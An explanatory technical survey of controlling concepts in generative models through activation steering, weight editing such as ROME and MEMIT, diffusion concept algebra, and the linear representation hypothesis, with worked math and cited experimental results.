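# Controlling concepts in AI models by editing their internal representations

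## What it means to control a concept inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called internal representations. Researchers can change what a model writes by changing those numbers while it runs, or by changing the weights, the learned parameters that produce them. They usually want to control a concept, meaning a variable such as sex, language or occupation whose value can differ while other properties stay fixed. Facts can be treated the same way. The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is a variable whose usual value is Paris, and researchers can try to set it to Rome.

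The common ancestor of this work is an observation about word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. In such a space, roughly,

$$\text{king} - \text{queen} \approx \text{man} - \text{woman}.$$

Subtracting the vector for the word "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". This means that "woman" minus "man" is about the same vector as "queen" minus "king". Each subtraction cancels what the two words share, so the vector that remains seems to stand for sex. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) calls this perhaps the best-known case of a concept that corresponds to a direction in a space of vectors. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of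 more than 130 papers, reports that early work on steering language models assumed that their internal representations have the same structure.

### From text to the next word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that reflects the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

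$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, or activation, which consists of the numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. The term $a$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions. In models that write text from left to right, attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. The term $m$ comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

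In the equation, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so each token position carries a running sum, called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, this vector has several thousand entries and passes through 32 layers.

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state of the final token and computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

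Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model predicts the next token from the hidden state at "of", a word with no particular connection to Paris. The information that points to Paris has to enter the residual stream somewhere, most plausibly at the tokens of the tower's name, and attention has to carry it to "of". An editor could intervene at any token and any layer along the way.

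### Prompts, activations and weights

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get different output, but the model may ignore information in the prompt. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, one sentence from a person's biography and asked for the person's occupation. GPT-J ranked the right answer first among 28 candidates only 55% of the time. In one of their examples, the prompt mentions Anita's law office, and the model then describes her as a nurse. GPT-J is weak by today's standards, but Hernandez and colleagues expected versions of the problem to persist in later models.

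An activation edit changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. The simplest kind adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at some layer. The model returns to its original behavior when the vector is no longer added. An edit applied to one token at one layer can be narrow enough to target one person in a sentence, such as Anita, without affecting the others.

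A weight edit is a lasting change to the model's parameters, so the model processes every later prompt with the altered weights. This suits a fact the model learned in training, such as the location of a landmark, but it doesn't help with Anita's occupation, which appears only in the prompt.

Three lines of work from 2022 and 2023 apply these ideas. Wang and colleagues' concept algebra, which they studied in the image generator Stable Diffusion, changes one concept in a picture, such as its artistic style, and aims to keep the rest. Meng and colleagues rewrite facts in a language model's weights, first one at a time with ROME and then thousands at once with MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced. Hernandez and colleagues' REMEDI turns a phrase such as "plays the oboe" into an edit of one hidden state.

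The evidence is mixed on whether editing a model's representations controls its behavior better than prompting does. Wehner and colleagues collected published comparisons and concluded that editing representations tends to work better than prompting or fine-tuning (further training on examples). But *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a large benchmark on Google's Gemma-2 models in which prompting outperformed every steering method based on representations. The benchmark probably deserves more weight, because published comparisons may reflect researchers' bias toward their own new methods.

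### Reading a concept and writing it

A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states. The simplest probe is a vector $w$ whose score $w^\top h$ on a hidden state $h$ should be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. An intervention changes the hidden state, for example by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

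It is tempting to find a concept with a probe and then push along the same vector. This can fail for several reasons.

Sometimes a hidden state contains information that doesn't help with the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy (chance was 50%), and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to 60–63%.

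Later layers may also not use the information a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* using BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed directions from the hidden states until no linear probe could recover phrase beginnings, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. (When they masked the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell by about a point.) A probe could read fine-grained parts of speech about as easily, but removing them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so much of the drop came from losing part-of-speech information specifically. Phrase beginnings may still matter earlier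 in BERT, since Elazar and colleagues suggest that lower layers had already processed them.

Even when the model uses a concept, the best vector for detecting it can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose the hidden states of true answers and of false answers form two clouds, with the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$, joining their centers. If both clouds spread widely in some direction, a good classifier gives that direction less weight, which tilts its vector away from $\Delta\mu$ and toward $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the clouds. The tilt helps to classify examples but not to move a hidden state from one cloud to the other.

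Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of vectors between these two in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each vector so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96–98% of the time. For truthfulness, the best probe vector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference. A vector's accuracy as a probe is therefore no guide to how well it will steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) also reports that the layer where a probe reads a concept best is not the one where steering works best.

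Steering can also fail outright. Research in behavioral economics has found that people take different risks after a loss they have settled than after a loss on paper. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a vector in Gemma 3 4B that separated settled from paper outcomes, including in prompts they had not used to compute it. They then added the vector at four strengths and subtracted it at one while the model placed bets. The median change in the bets was zero every time, and reversing the vector did not reverse the small average shifts. They tested only one small model, steered at one layer, and a different intervention might have worked.

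Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in terms of causal inference in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Probe accuracy measures an association, which could arise because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the hidden state and the behavior. An intervention can test whether the hidden state itself affects the behavior. Even a successful intervention shows only that intervening at that spot changes the behavior under the conditions tested, which is a weaker claim than having identified the model's mechanism.

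### Five demands, tried on the Eiffel Tower

Whether an intervention that changes a model's output counts as controlling the concept depends on how strictly we define control. In the standard example, Meng and colleagues changed one weight matrix in GPT-J to insert the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

At minimum, the concept must take the chosen value. Efficacy measures how often the edited model gives the intended answer to the prompt the edit targeted. Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. This test is lenient because a third answer could still be more probable than both. Friedman and Song (2026) made the same Paris-to-Rome edit with MEMIT in Gemma-2-2B and report in *Circuit-Diff* that Rome became the most probable next token, which is a stricter test.

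The effect should also hold across contexts, which researchers call generalization. The GPT-J edit holds in two prompts that don't resemble the sentence used to make it. Asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model recommends a train to Rome, and it places the tower across from the Vatican. Both prompts name the tower, however. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tested ROME mostly on GPT-2, found that edits tended to stop working when the prompt described the subject without naming it. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

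An edit must also leave other concepts unchanged, a property called specificity. If it moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the Louvre should remain in Paris. A crude edit can score perfectly on efficacy by making "Rome" more likely everywhere. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on each new fact, efficacy reached 100%, but the true answer remained more likely than the inserted one on only 10% of prompts about neighboring subjects, down from 83% before any edit. ROME does far better on this measure, but prompts about neighboring subjects don't reveal every unintended change. The LessWrong post relays an example from another project, in which a model had been edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt said that the Louvre is cool and then began a sentence about where Barack Obama is from, the model supplied "Rome".

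Activation edits also change behavior they weren't meant to change, and a careless test will miss this. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. Agreement on topics where the model had been sycophantic fell by 89%, but agreement with plainly correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. A test with only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model almost never agreed with those even before steering.

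The text must also stay fluent. Meng and colleagues measure this with a score that drops when a model repeats itself. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the new facts lowered the score from 622 to 388. Steering vectors usually start to damage the text when they are applied too strongly. In Buchan's experiment, at least 88% of answers remained valid up to strength 2, but fewer than 68% did at strength 4.

The last requirement is that the edit's logical consequences also hold, and the tower edit does worst on this one. According to the LessWrong post, when a prompt starts from Rome and asks for its famous tower, the edited model produces text about the Colosseum. When the prompt starts from Paris, the model still places the Eiffel Tower there. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the first failure. ROME edits associations in only one direction, so changing a fact and its reverse takes two separate edits.

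Meng and colleagues say a good edit should change related facts and leave unrelated ones alone, but further from the edited fact, it becomes unclear which facts are related. The raters' guide in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses the example of the Champ de Mars, the park beside the Eiffel Tower, after an edit that moves the tower to Rome. A passage that keeps both the park and the tower in Paris is consistent with itself but contradicts the edit. A passage that puts the park in Rome, next to the tower, counts as consistent with the edit. Yet a model loses points on the specificity test for moving the Louvre, which is also a Paris landmark. The editor therefore has to decide whether the park should move before anyone can score the model's answer about it.

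## Wang et al.: changing one concept in an image generator

Whether an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also move the Champ de Mars depends on which properties can change independently. Wang and colleagues worked out a mathematical condition for this independence in image generators. If a picture's style and content meet the condition, concept algebra should be able to change one without changing the other.

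### Diffusion models and the score

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that makes pictures by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and adjust the network until it can estimate what they added. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little of the estimated noise at each step. The network also takes the user's prompt as input, which affects its estimate. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture (16,384 numbers for 512 by 512 pixels), which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

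Estimating the noise amounts to estimating a quantity called the score. If $y$ is the noisy picture and $x$ is the prompt, the score is

$$s[x](y) = \nabla_y \log p(y \mid x).$$

This is a vector with one entry for each number in $y$. It points in the direction in which a small change to the picture would most quickly raise the picture's log-probability given the prompt. Concept algebra edits this vector, so it acts on the network's output at each denoising step, whereas the activation edits described earlier act on hidden states inside the network.

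Image generators already do some arithmetic with scores. In classifier-free guidance, which *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) calls a broadly used trick, the program computes one score with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Bayes' rule explains what the difference means. As *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) sets out,

$$\nabla_y \log p(y \mid x) - \nabla_y \log p(y) = \nabla_y \log p(x \mid y),$$

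so the difference points toward pictures that the prompt describes better. A score minus a baseline score is called a centered score, and Wang and colleagues' theory is about centered scores.

### When two concepts can be separated

In this theory, a concept variable is a hidden variable that the prompt affects and that affects the picture. Most prompts leave some concepts open. "A portrait of a mathematician" doesn't mention sex, but a model may still draw mostly men. The prompt therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over the concept's values, which Wang and colleagues call a concept distribution. Adding "female" to the prompt moves nearly all the probability to one value.

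These defaults are easy to find. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) compared Stable Diffusion's hidden states for prompts that named only a profession with those for prompts that also specified a sex. For chefs, construction workers and police officers, the neutral prompt was closer to the male version than to the female one. The model produced the fewest pictures of women for professions that leaned male in this way.

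Now take two concepts, $Z$ (say, style) and $W$ (say, content), and a prompt that sets them independently, with distributions $Q_Z$ and $Q_W$. The centered score $\bar s$ is arithmetically composable if it is always a sum of two parts,

$$\bar s[Q_Z Q_W] = r_Z[Q_Z] + r_W[Q_W],$$

where $r_Z$ lies in a fixed subspace for style and $r_W$ in a fixed subspace for content. ("Fixed" here means the same for all prompts. The subspaces can differ from one noisy picture to the next.) This generalizes the king and queen example, in which sex corresponded to a single direction.

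Wang and colleagues derive this property from one they call causal separability. Two concepts $Z$ and $W$ are causally separable if one can recode the picture, smoothly and without losing information, as a pair $(y_Z, y_W)$, where $y_Z$ depends only on $Z$ and $y_W$ only on $W$. For style and content, $y_Z$ might be the color palette and brushwork, and $y_W$ the layout of the objects.

The proof is short. If the concepts are separable and the prompt sets them independently, the probability of the picture is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, times a factor $|J(y)|$ that corrects for the change of coordinates. Taking logarithms gives

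$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y_Z \mid Q_Z) + \log p(y_W \mid Q_W) + \log |J(y)|.$$

The score is the gradient of this sum. The last term doesn't depend on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the baseline score. This leaves one term that depends only on the style distribution and one that depends only on the content distribution. Park, Choe and Veitch later adapted causal separability to language models.

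This argument doesn't fully cover a working diffusion model. The network estimates the scores of noisy pictures, so the split has to hold at every noise level, and noise can destroy it. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) studied a related method that combines concepts by adding their scores. They proved that the method generates the right pictures if each concept controls its own set of pixels, or its own set of coordinates after a rotation. They could not guarantee this for other ways of recoding the picture.

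The problem occurred in their experiments with colored objects. The theory predicts that, without noise, all pairs of colors combine equally well. In practice, yellow objects combined with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with brown, gray, green or red ones. Yellow differs from the gray background mainly in the blue channel of the image, and the three colors that worked are the ones that match the background in that channel.

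### The projection edit

Suppose the original prompt is "a mall in photorealistic style" and the user wants a painting of the same mall. The user first writes a set of prompts that differ only in style, with content that the model can easily draw in any style. At each denoising step, the program computes each prompt's score at the current noisy picture and takes the differences between the scores. If style and content are separable, the content part cancels and each difference lies in the style subspace.

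The program then takes the span of these differences and builds the matrix $P$ that projects any vector onto it. With many prompts it keeps only the leading directions, as Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) explain in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*. Finally, it computes the score $s_{\text{orig}}$ for the original prompt and the score $s_{\text{new}}$ for a prompt in the new style, and combines them:

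$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,s_{\text{orig}} + P\,s_{\text{new}}.$$

The first term removes the old style from the original score, and the second inserts the new one. The scores don't need to be centered, because subtracting the same baseline from both and adding it back at the end gives the same result.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the style subspace is the line along the unit vector $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $s_{\text{orig}} = (2, 1)$ and $s_{\text{new}} = (-1, 2)$. To project a vector onto the line, we take its dot product with $u$ and multiply $u$ by the result.

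- For the original score, the dot product is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the style part is $(1.2, 1.6)$ and the rest is $(0.8, -0.6)$.
- For the new score, the dot product is $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 2 = 1$, so the style part is $(0.6, 0.8)$.
- The edited score is $(0.8, -0.6) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2)$.

The score along $u$ has gone from 2 to 1, its value under the new prompt, while the score along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is still 1. If we had switched to $s_{\text{new}}$ instead, the score along the perpendicular direction would have gone from 1 to $-2$, and the content would have changed along with the style.

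How many dimensions does a concept need? If it has $L$ possible values, the answer is at most $L - 1$. Hold the other concepts fixed and write $s[z_l]$ for the score when the concept has its $l$-th value. A prompt that leaves the concept open mixes the $L$ possibilities, and differentiating the logarithm of the mixture gives

$$s[Q_Z](y) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} p(z_l \mid y)\, s[z_l](y).$$

The weights are the probabilities of each value given the noisy picture, so they add up to 1. Every score the concept can produce at this $y$ is therefore a weighted average of the same $L$ points. Averages of two points lie on a line and averages of three lie in a plane, so the differences between scores for $L$ points span at most $L - 1$ dimensions. Sex with two values needs one direction in Stable Diffusion's 16,384-dimensional space, and a set of 28 styles needs at most 27.

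The edit also relies on the style and content subspaces being perpendicular, which composability alone doesn't guarantee. If they aren't, projecting onto the style subspace also picks up some of the content, and the edit replaces that too. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) measured the overlap in SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion, using prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. She compared how each prompt shifted the hidden states relative to no prompt. Shifts from different categories had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 for shifts from the same category. Perpendicular vectors would have a similarity of 0.

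Part of that overlap may reflect the difference between having a prompt and having none, and that part would cancel when one prompt's score is subtracted from another's. But the measurement isn't encouraging for concept algebra, which operates in the compressed picture space, because the categories were less distinct there than in the hidden states.

### Tests on Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues' main experiment used 49 combinations of content and style that are unlikely to occur together in training data. Ten people compared pictures made by concept algebra, by prompting for the combination, and by score composition, which adds the score for the content prompt to the score for the style prompt.

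| Raters' choice | Share |
|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 0.476 |
| Direct prompting | 0.162 |
| Score composition | 0.164 |
| None of them | 0.198 |

Raters chose concept algebra almost three times as often as either alternative. The comparison with score composition is more informative about the theory, because both methods use the same kind of ingredients but only concept algebra removes the old style before inserting the new one. The comparison with prompting is harder to generalize because the researchers picked combinations that prompts handle badly, and newer image generators follow unusual prompts better than Stable Diffusion did in 2023. Even with these combinations, raters chose something other than concept algebra slightly more than half the time.

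They also edited sex in portraits of mathematicians and nurses, two professions for which the model defaults to opposite sexes. Concept distributions suit this task because the aim can be to change how often the model draws women, as well as to set the sex in a single picture. The sex subspace is one-dimensional here, so the edit changes very little of the score.

In another example, they changed the subject of a picture using a mask. A subject occupies one region, so the mask can serve as $P$. The program uses the new score inside the mask and keeps the original score outside it. This is close to the case Bradley and colleagues proved, in which each concept controls its own pixels. That condition probably fails at the edges, though, because subjects cast shadows and hide things behind them.

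### Deer, humans and bread

Concept algebra failed when Wang and colleagues applied it to sex and species, trying to edit one while keeping the other. It failed even though the two concepts look independent. Deer and humans can each be male or female, and a prompt can ask for any of the four combinations.

The reason is that sex looks different in the two species. A male deer has antlers, and a male human may have a beard. No part of the picture depends on sex alone, so sex and species aren't causally separable. There is no reason to expect a sex direction computed from pictures of men and women to contain antlers, and projecting a deer's score onto it won't turn a doe into a buck.

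So two concepts have to affect the output in ways that don't depend on each other, even if they are logically independent and every combination of them exists. A user could get around the problem by computing a separate sex direction for deer, but would then need to know in advance which concepts interact and compute a new subspace for each interacting combination.

Separability can also fail where the theory doesn't clearly predict it. Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested concept algebra on food, trying to change the regional cuisine while keeping the ingredient. They projected the model's outputs for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and measured how well the outputs clustered by cuisine, using a silhouette score that runs from $-1$ to 1. They then adjusted for the average effect and spread of each ingredient and measured again. If the adjustment raises the score a lot, ingredients must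 have been affecting the cuisine subspace.

With prompts of the form "chicken in Chinese cuisine", the silhouette score rose from 0.33 to 0.61 after the adjustment. With prompts of the form "food in Chinese cuisine made with chicken", it was 0.61 before and 0.63 after. The concepts were the same both times, so how separable they are depends partly on how the user words the prompt. Rewording a prompt is easy, and the user can check whether it helped with the silhouette score.

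Rewording is less likely to help when the model strongly associates a food with a region. In a test with sushi, pasta, tacos and similar foods, the score was $-0.17$ before the adjustment and 0.54 after. When Zeng and colleagues edited "bread" into Japanese cuisine, they got sushi with a bread-like texture on top. A sandwich became sushi served on the bread, and chicken edited into fast food became a chicken-shaped burger. They suggest that the score captures texture more than meaning, and that using a single prompt per region worsened the model's stereotype of each cuisine.

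Some edits changed the wrong part of the picture. Moving a dish to an Asian cuisine often added chopsticks and small bowls of rice. Edits to the cooking method sometimes changed what was around the food instead of the food itself. Cooking methods clustered poorly both before and after the adjustment (0.11 each time for raw chicken), so the likely problem with these edits is that the subspace contains little information about cooking.

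### Computing cost and later methods

Concept algebra is slow. Ordinary guidance runs the network twice per denoising step. Editing the concept of sex takes five runs per step: two for the prompts that define the subspace, two for the original and new prompts, and one without a prompt. Editing style, with 28 styles defining the subspace, takes about 31. Over 50 steps, that is about 1,550 runs, compared with 100 for ordinary guidance.

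The program can't save the subspace and use it again, either, because the score differences depend on the current noisy picture. In *SCALEX*, Zeng and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving the score behind. They use the hidden states in the middle layer of Stable Diffusion's network, where they can extract a vector for a concept once and add it when generating other pictures. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports directions in hidden states that stay aligned through the middle and late denoising steps. (Whether a successful edit at some layer shows that the concept is stored there is a separate question, which Wang and Veitch took up in 2025.)

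Other methods kept the score differences and dropped the projection. *Concept Sliders* (2023) trains a small add-on to the network's weights for each concept, which users can then turn up or down. For a concept such as age, Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) write the target in *FreeSliders* as, in essence,

$$s_{\text{edit}} = s_{\text{base}} + \eta\,(s_{+} - s_{-}),$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scores for "old" and "young" prompts and $\eta$ sets the strength. Their own method computes this directly, without training, in three network runs per step. It uses only the base prompt for the first steps so that the main content of the picture can settle before the edit begins. This is cheaper than concept algebra and works for video and audio too, but it adds the new value without first removing the old one. Users also have to choose $\eta$, and Ezra and colleagues found that equal steps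 in $\eta$ don't give equal steps in the picture. A face can skip several decades of age between two settings.

A straight line may be the wrong shape for such concepts. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted the image generator FLUX.1 for five stages of a concept, for example from preteen to elderly, and recorded the changes that one layer made to the hidden states. The middle stages lay well off the line between the two ends. Steering along the line tended to keep the picture at the first stage and then jump to the last. When they instead steered along a curve fitted through all five stages, a measure of whether the picture changed in the intended direction rose from 0.108 to 0.170. Wang and colleagues' theory can in principle accommodate such a curve, since it allows a concept with five values up to four dimensions. The problem comes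 from simplifying the concept to a single direction.

Projection has survived mainly in methods that edit weights. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) changes the matrices through which the text of the prompt enters the image network. It looks for a matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in \text{edit}} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{keep}} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2,$$

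where the $c$ are vectors for pieces of text and the $v^*$ are the outputs the editor wants. The second sum penalizes changes to concepts on a list to keep, but still allows them. Later methods impose stricter protection by projecting the edit so that it has no effect at all on a chosen subspace. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) explains why even this isn't perfect in practice. The model adds a vector for a word's position to the vector for the word itself, and an edit that ignores the word can still react to its position.

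*What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that projection helps. In the study, two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs that edit Stable Diffusion's weights, for example so that every cat comes out green. All 24 of Astra's first programs projected the edit away from a protected subspace, and none of Opus's did. In new scenes, Astra's edits produced a picture that contained the subject and matched the description 37.7% of the time, compared with 27.7% for a strong hand-written method and 40.4% for the unedited model when simply prompted for the change. The result is exploratory, and projection may not explain all of the improvement over the hand-written method, because Astra's programs also differed from it in other ways.

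Gao and colleagues then gave the language models the scores of their edits and let them write new programs. They used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure the share of pictures that were closer to the new description than to the old one. For Astra, this share rose by 6.2 points, but the share that contained the subject and matched the description fell by 9.7 points. In one of their examples, the edit counts as a success under CLIP although the subject has disappeared from the picture. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces a benchmark that would penalize such an edit more directly. It checks that the original picture has the old attribute and lacks the new one, then uses a model to check each attribute that should have stayed the same.

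## Do concepts correspond to directions in language models?

Concept algebra uses scores, which exist because a picture can change by a tiny amount in any direction. Text has no direct equivalent, since no word is a tiny step away from "king". In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) kept Wang and colleagues' idea of a concept but replaced the scores with two kinds of vector that language models already contain.

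The linear representation hypothesis is the informal idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in a vector space. Researchers had used it to mean at least three things: that the vectors between word pairs that differ in one concept are parallel, that a linear probe can read the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues worked out how these claims relate at the last step of a language model.

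### One vector for reading and another for steering

Call the last hidden state for a context $x$ the vector $\lambda(x)$. Each word $y$ in the vocabulary also has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$. (For simplicity, the theory treats every token as a word.) In this notation, the softmax gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}.$$

Counterfactual word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for sex, define a concept. Two concepts count as causally separable if they can vary independently. Sex and language can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. This condition is looser than the one for pictures. Sex and species would meet it, because "buck", "doe", "man" and "woman" are all words.

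A concept $W$ has an output direction $\bar\gamma_W$ only if, for every pair of words that differ in that concept, the difference between the two words' vectors is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma_W$. The vector from "buck" to "doe" would therefore have to point in the same direction as the vector from "man" to "woman".

If such a direction exists, it works as a probe. The denominator of the softmax cancels when we compare two words, so

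$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma_W,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same vector predicts the choice between "roi" and "reine", with a different $\alpha$. It also avoids a weakness of trained probes. If French text were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could learn to detect men as well, whereas $\bar\gamma$ for French would not pick up that correlation.

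Steering needs a vector that can be added to $\lambda(x)$. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which differ in what they imply about sex but not about any separable concept. If the differences between such contexts all point the same way, that direction is the steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$. It must satisfy

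$$\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is separable from $W$. Adding $c\bar\lambda_W$ to the context vector then raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to $c$. The log odds of "roi" over "king" stay the same, because the extra term is a multiple of $\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z$, which is zero.

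So even in this idealized setting, a concept has one vector for reading and another for steering. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best probe for truthfulness was a poor steering vector.

### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

Can we use the angle between two output directions to tell whether the concepts are independent? Not safely. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and replace every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$. The products don't change:

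$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1} A \gamma = \lambda^\top \gamma.$$

Every probability stays the same, but the angles between word vectors generally change. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not favor one set of angles over another.

Park and colleagues therefore look for a different inner product, one under which separable concepts are orthogonal. They assume that learning one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary says little about the value of a separable concept. For example, learning that the word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the causal inner product

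$$\langle x, y \rangle_C = x^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} y,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output word vectors. (The assumption leaves one positive number free per dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.) The same matrix turns a reading vector into a steering vector: $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$.

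As an example in two dimensions, let the output direction for sex be $x = (1, 0)$ and the one for language be $y = (1, 1)$, with

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Euclidean angle between $x$ and $y$ is 45 degrees. But $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}y = (0, 1)$, and its dot product with $x$ is 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

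If we steer the model by adding $x$ itself to the context vector, the score for sex rises by $x^\top x = 1$, but the score for language also rises by $x^\top y = 1$, so the model becomes more likely to produce French. To change the score for sex without changing the score for language, we should instead add $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}x = (1, -1)$, whose dot product is 1 with $x$ and 0 with $y$.

We can also change coordinates so that the problem disappears. The matrix

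$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends $x$ to $(1, 0)$ and $y$ to $(0, 1)$, which stand at a right angle. The steering vector is a context vector, so it transforms by $A^{-\top}$ and becomes $(1, 0)$, the same as the new reading vector. In these coordinates, ordinary angles agree with the causal inner product, and a single vector serves for both reading and steering.

### Tests on word pairs

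Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb tense, capitalization, sex and language. They used between 4 and 63 word pairs for each concept. They left out one pair at a time, computed the concept's direction from the others and checked whether the missing pair lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

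The direction from French to Spanish words also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, although the researchers had computed it only from word pairs. The direction for sex did not separate the passages.

For steering, they used prompts such as "Long live the", after which the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the vector for sex raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word. But after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at the highest strength was "woman", with "queen" second. The theory covers only the odds between paired words, so it doesn't predict which word in the whole vocabulary will be most likely.

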